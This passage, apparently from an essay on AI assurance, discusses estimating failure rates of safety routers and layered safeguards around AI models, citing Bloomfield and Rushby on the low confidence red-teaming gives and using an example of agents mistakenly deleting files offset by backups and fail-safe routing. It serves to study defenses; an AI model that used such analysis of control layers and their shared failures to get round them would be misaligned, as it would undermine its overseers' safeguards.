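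The case against is that people tend to repeat a figure such as 1 in 10,000 without the assumptions behind it. Executives and regulators may compare it with the failure rate of a valve, even though the valve's figure comes from records of similar valves and the router's comes from guesses about attackers. A company under pressure to launch can also adjust the guesses until its router passes. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) accept that adding a different kind of component probably makes a system much safer, but warn that the improvement is very hard to measure. They consider the confidence that red-teaming and similar tests provide "very low", and say that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort.

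Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that modern aircraft accidents have come from software safety requirements that were wrong or incomplete, not from software that failed to meet them. A router that caught every request on a company's list of dangers would have a measured failure rate of zero, even if it missed a danger that nobody had listed.

For deliberate misuse, the objection about false precision seems to rule out using these methods to certify a threshold, but they can still be used to reject one. The three layers in the allocation example miss their target even if they fail independently, so the operator can reject the design without knowing how much their failures overlap. Meeting the target would have proved very little, because the calculation left out shared failures and new attacks.

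The methods are more useful for accidents, where nobody is searching for the router's weak point and people can measure the error rate from ordinary logs. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 file-management tasks a year and delete something important by mistake in 1 of every 1,000, or 100 times a year. If a conventional backup system fails to restore the files 1 time in 1,000, the company permanently loses data about once in ten years.

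Sending the riskiest tasks to a more careful model might halve the mistakes and so the losses. A second backup, on separate equipment and as reliable as the first, could reduce the losses by much more, and engineers have decades of records on how often backups fail. Similarly, when nobody can fully verify an AI component, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding it with simpler safeguards that people can check thoroughly. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists strategies that don't require a probability, such as building in more strength than seems necessary, dividing a system into compartments and making it fail safely. A router fails safely if it sends a request to the careful tier whenever its classifier crashes or takes too long to respond.
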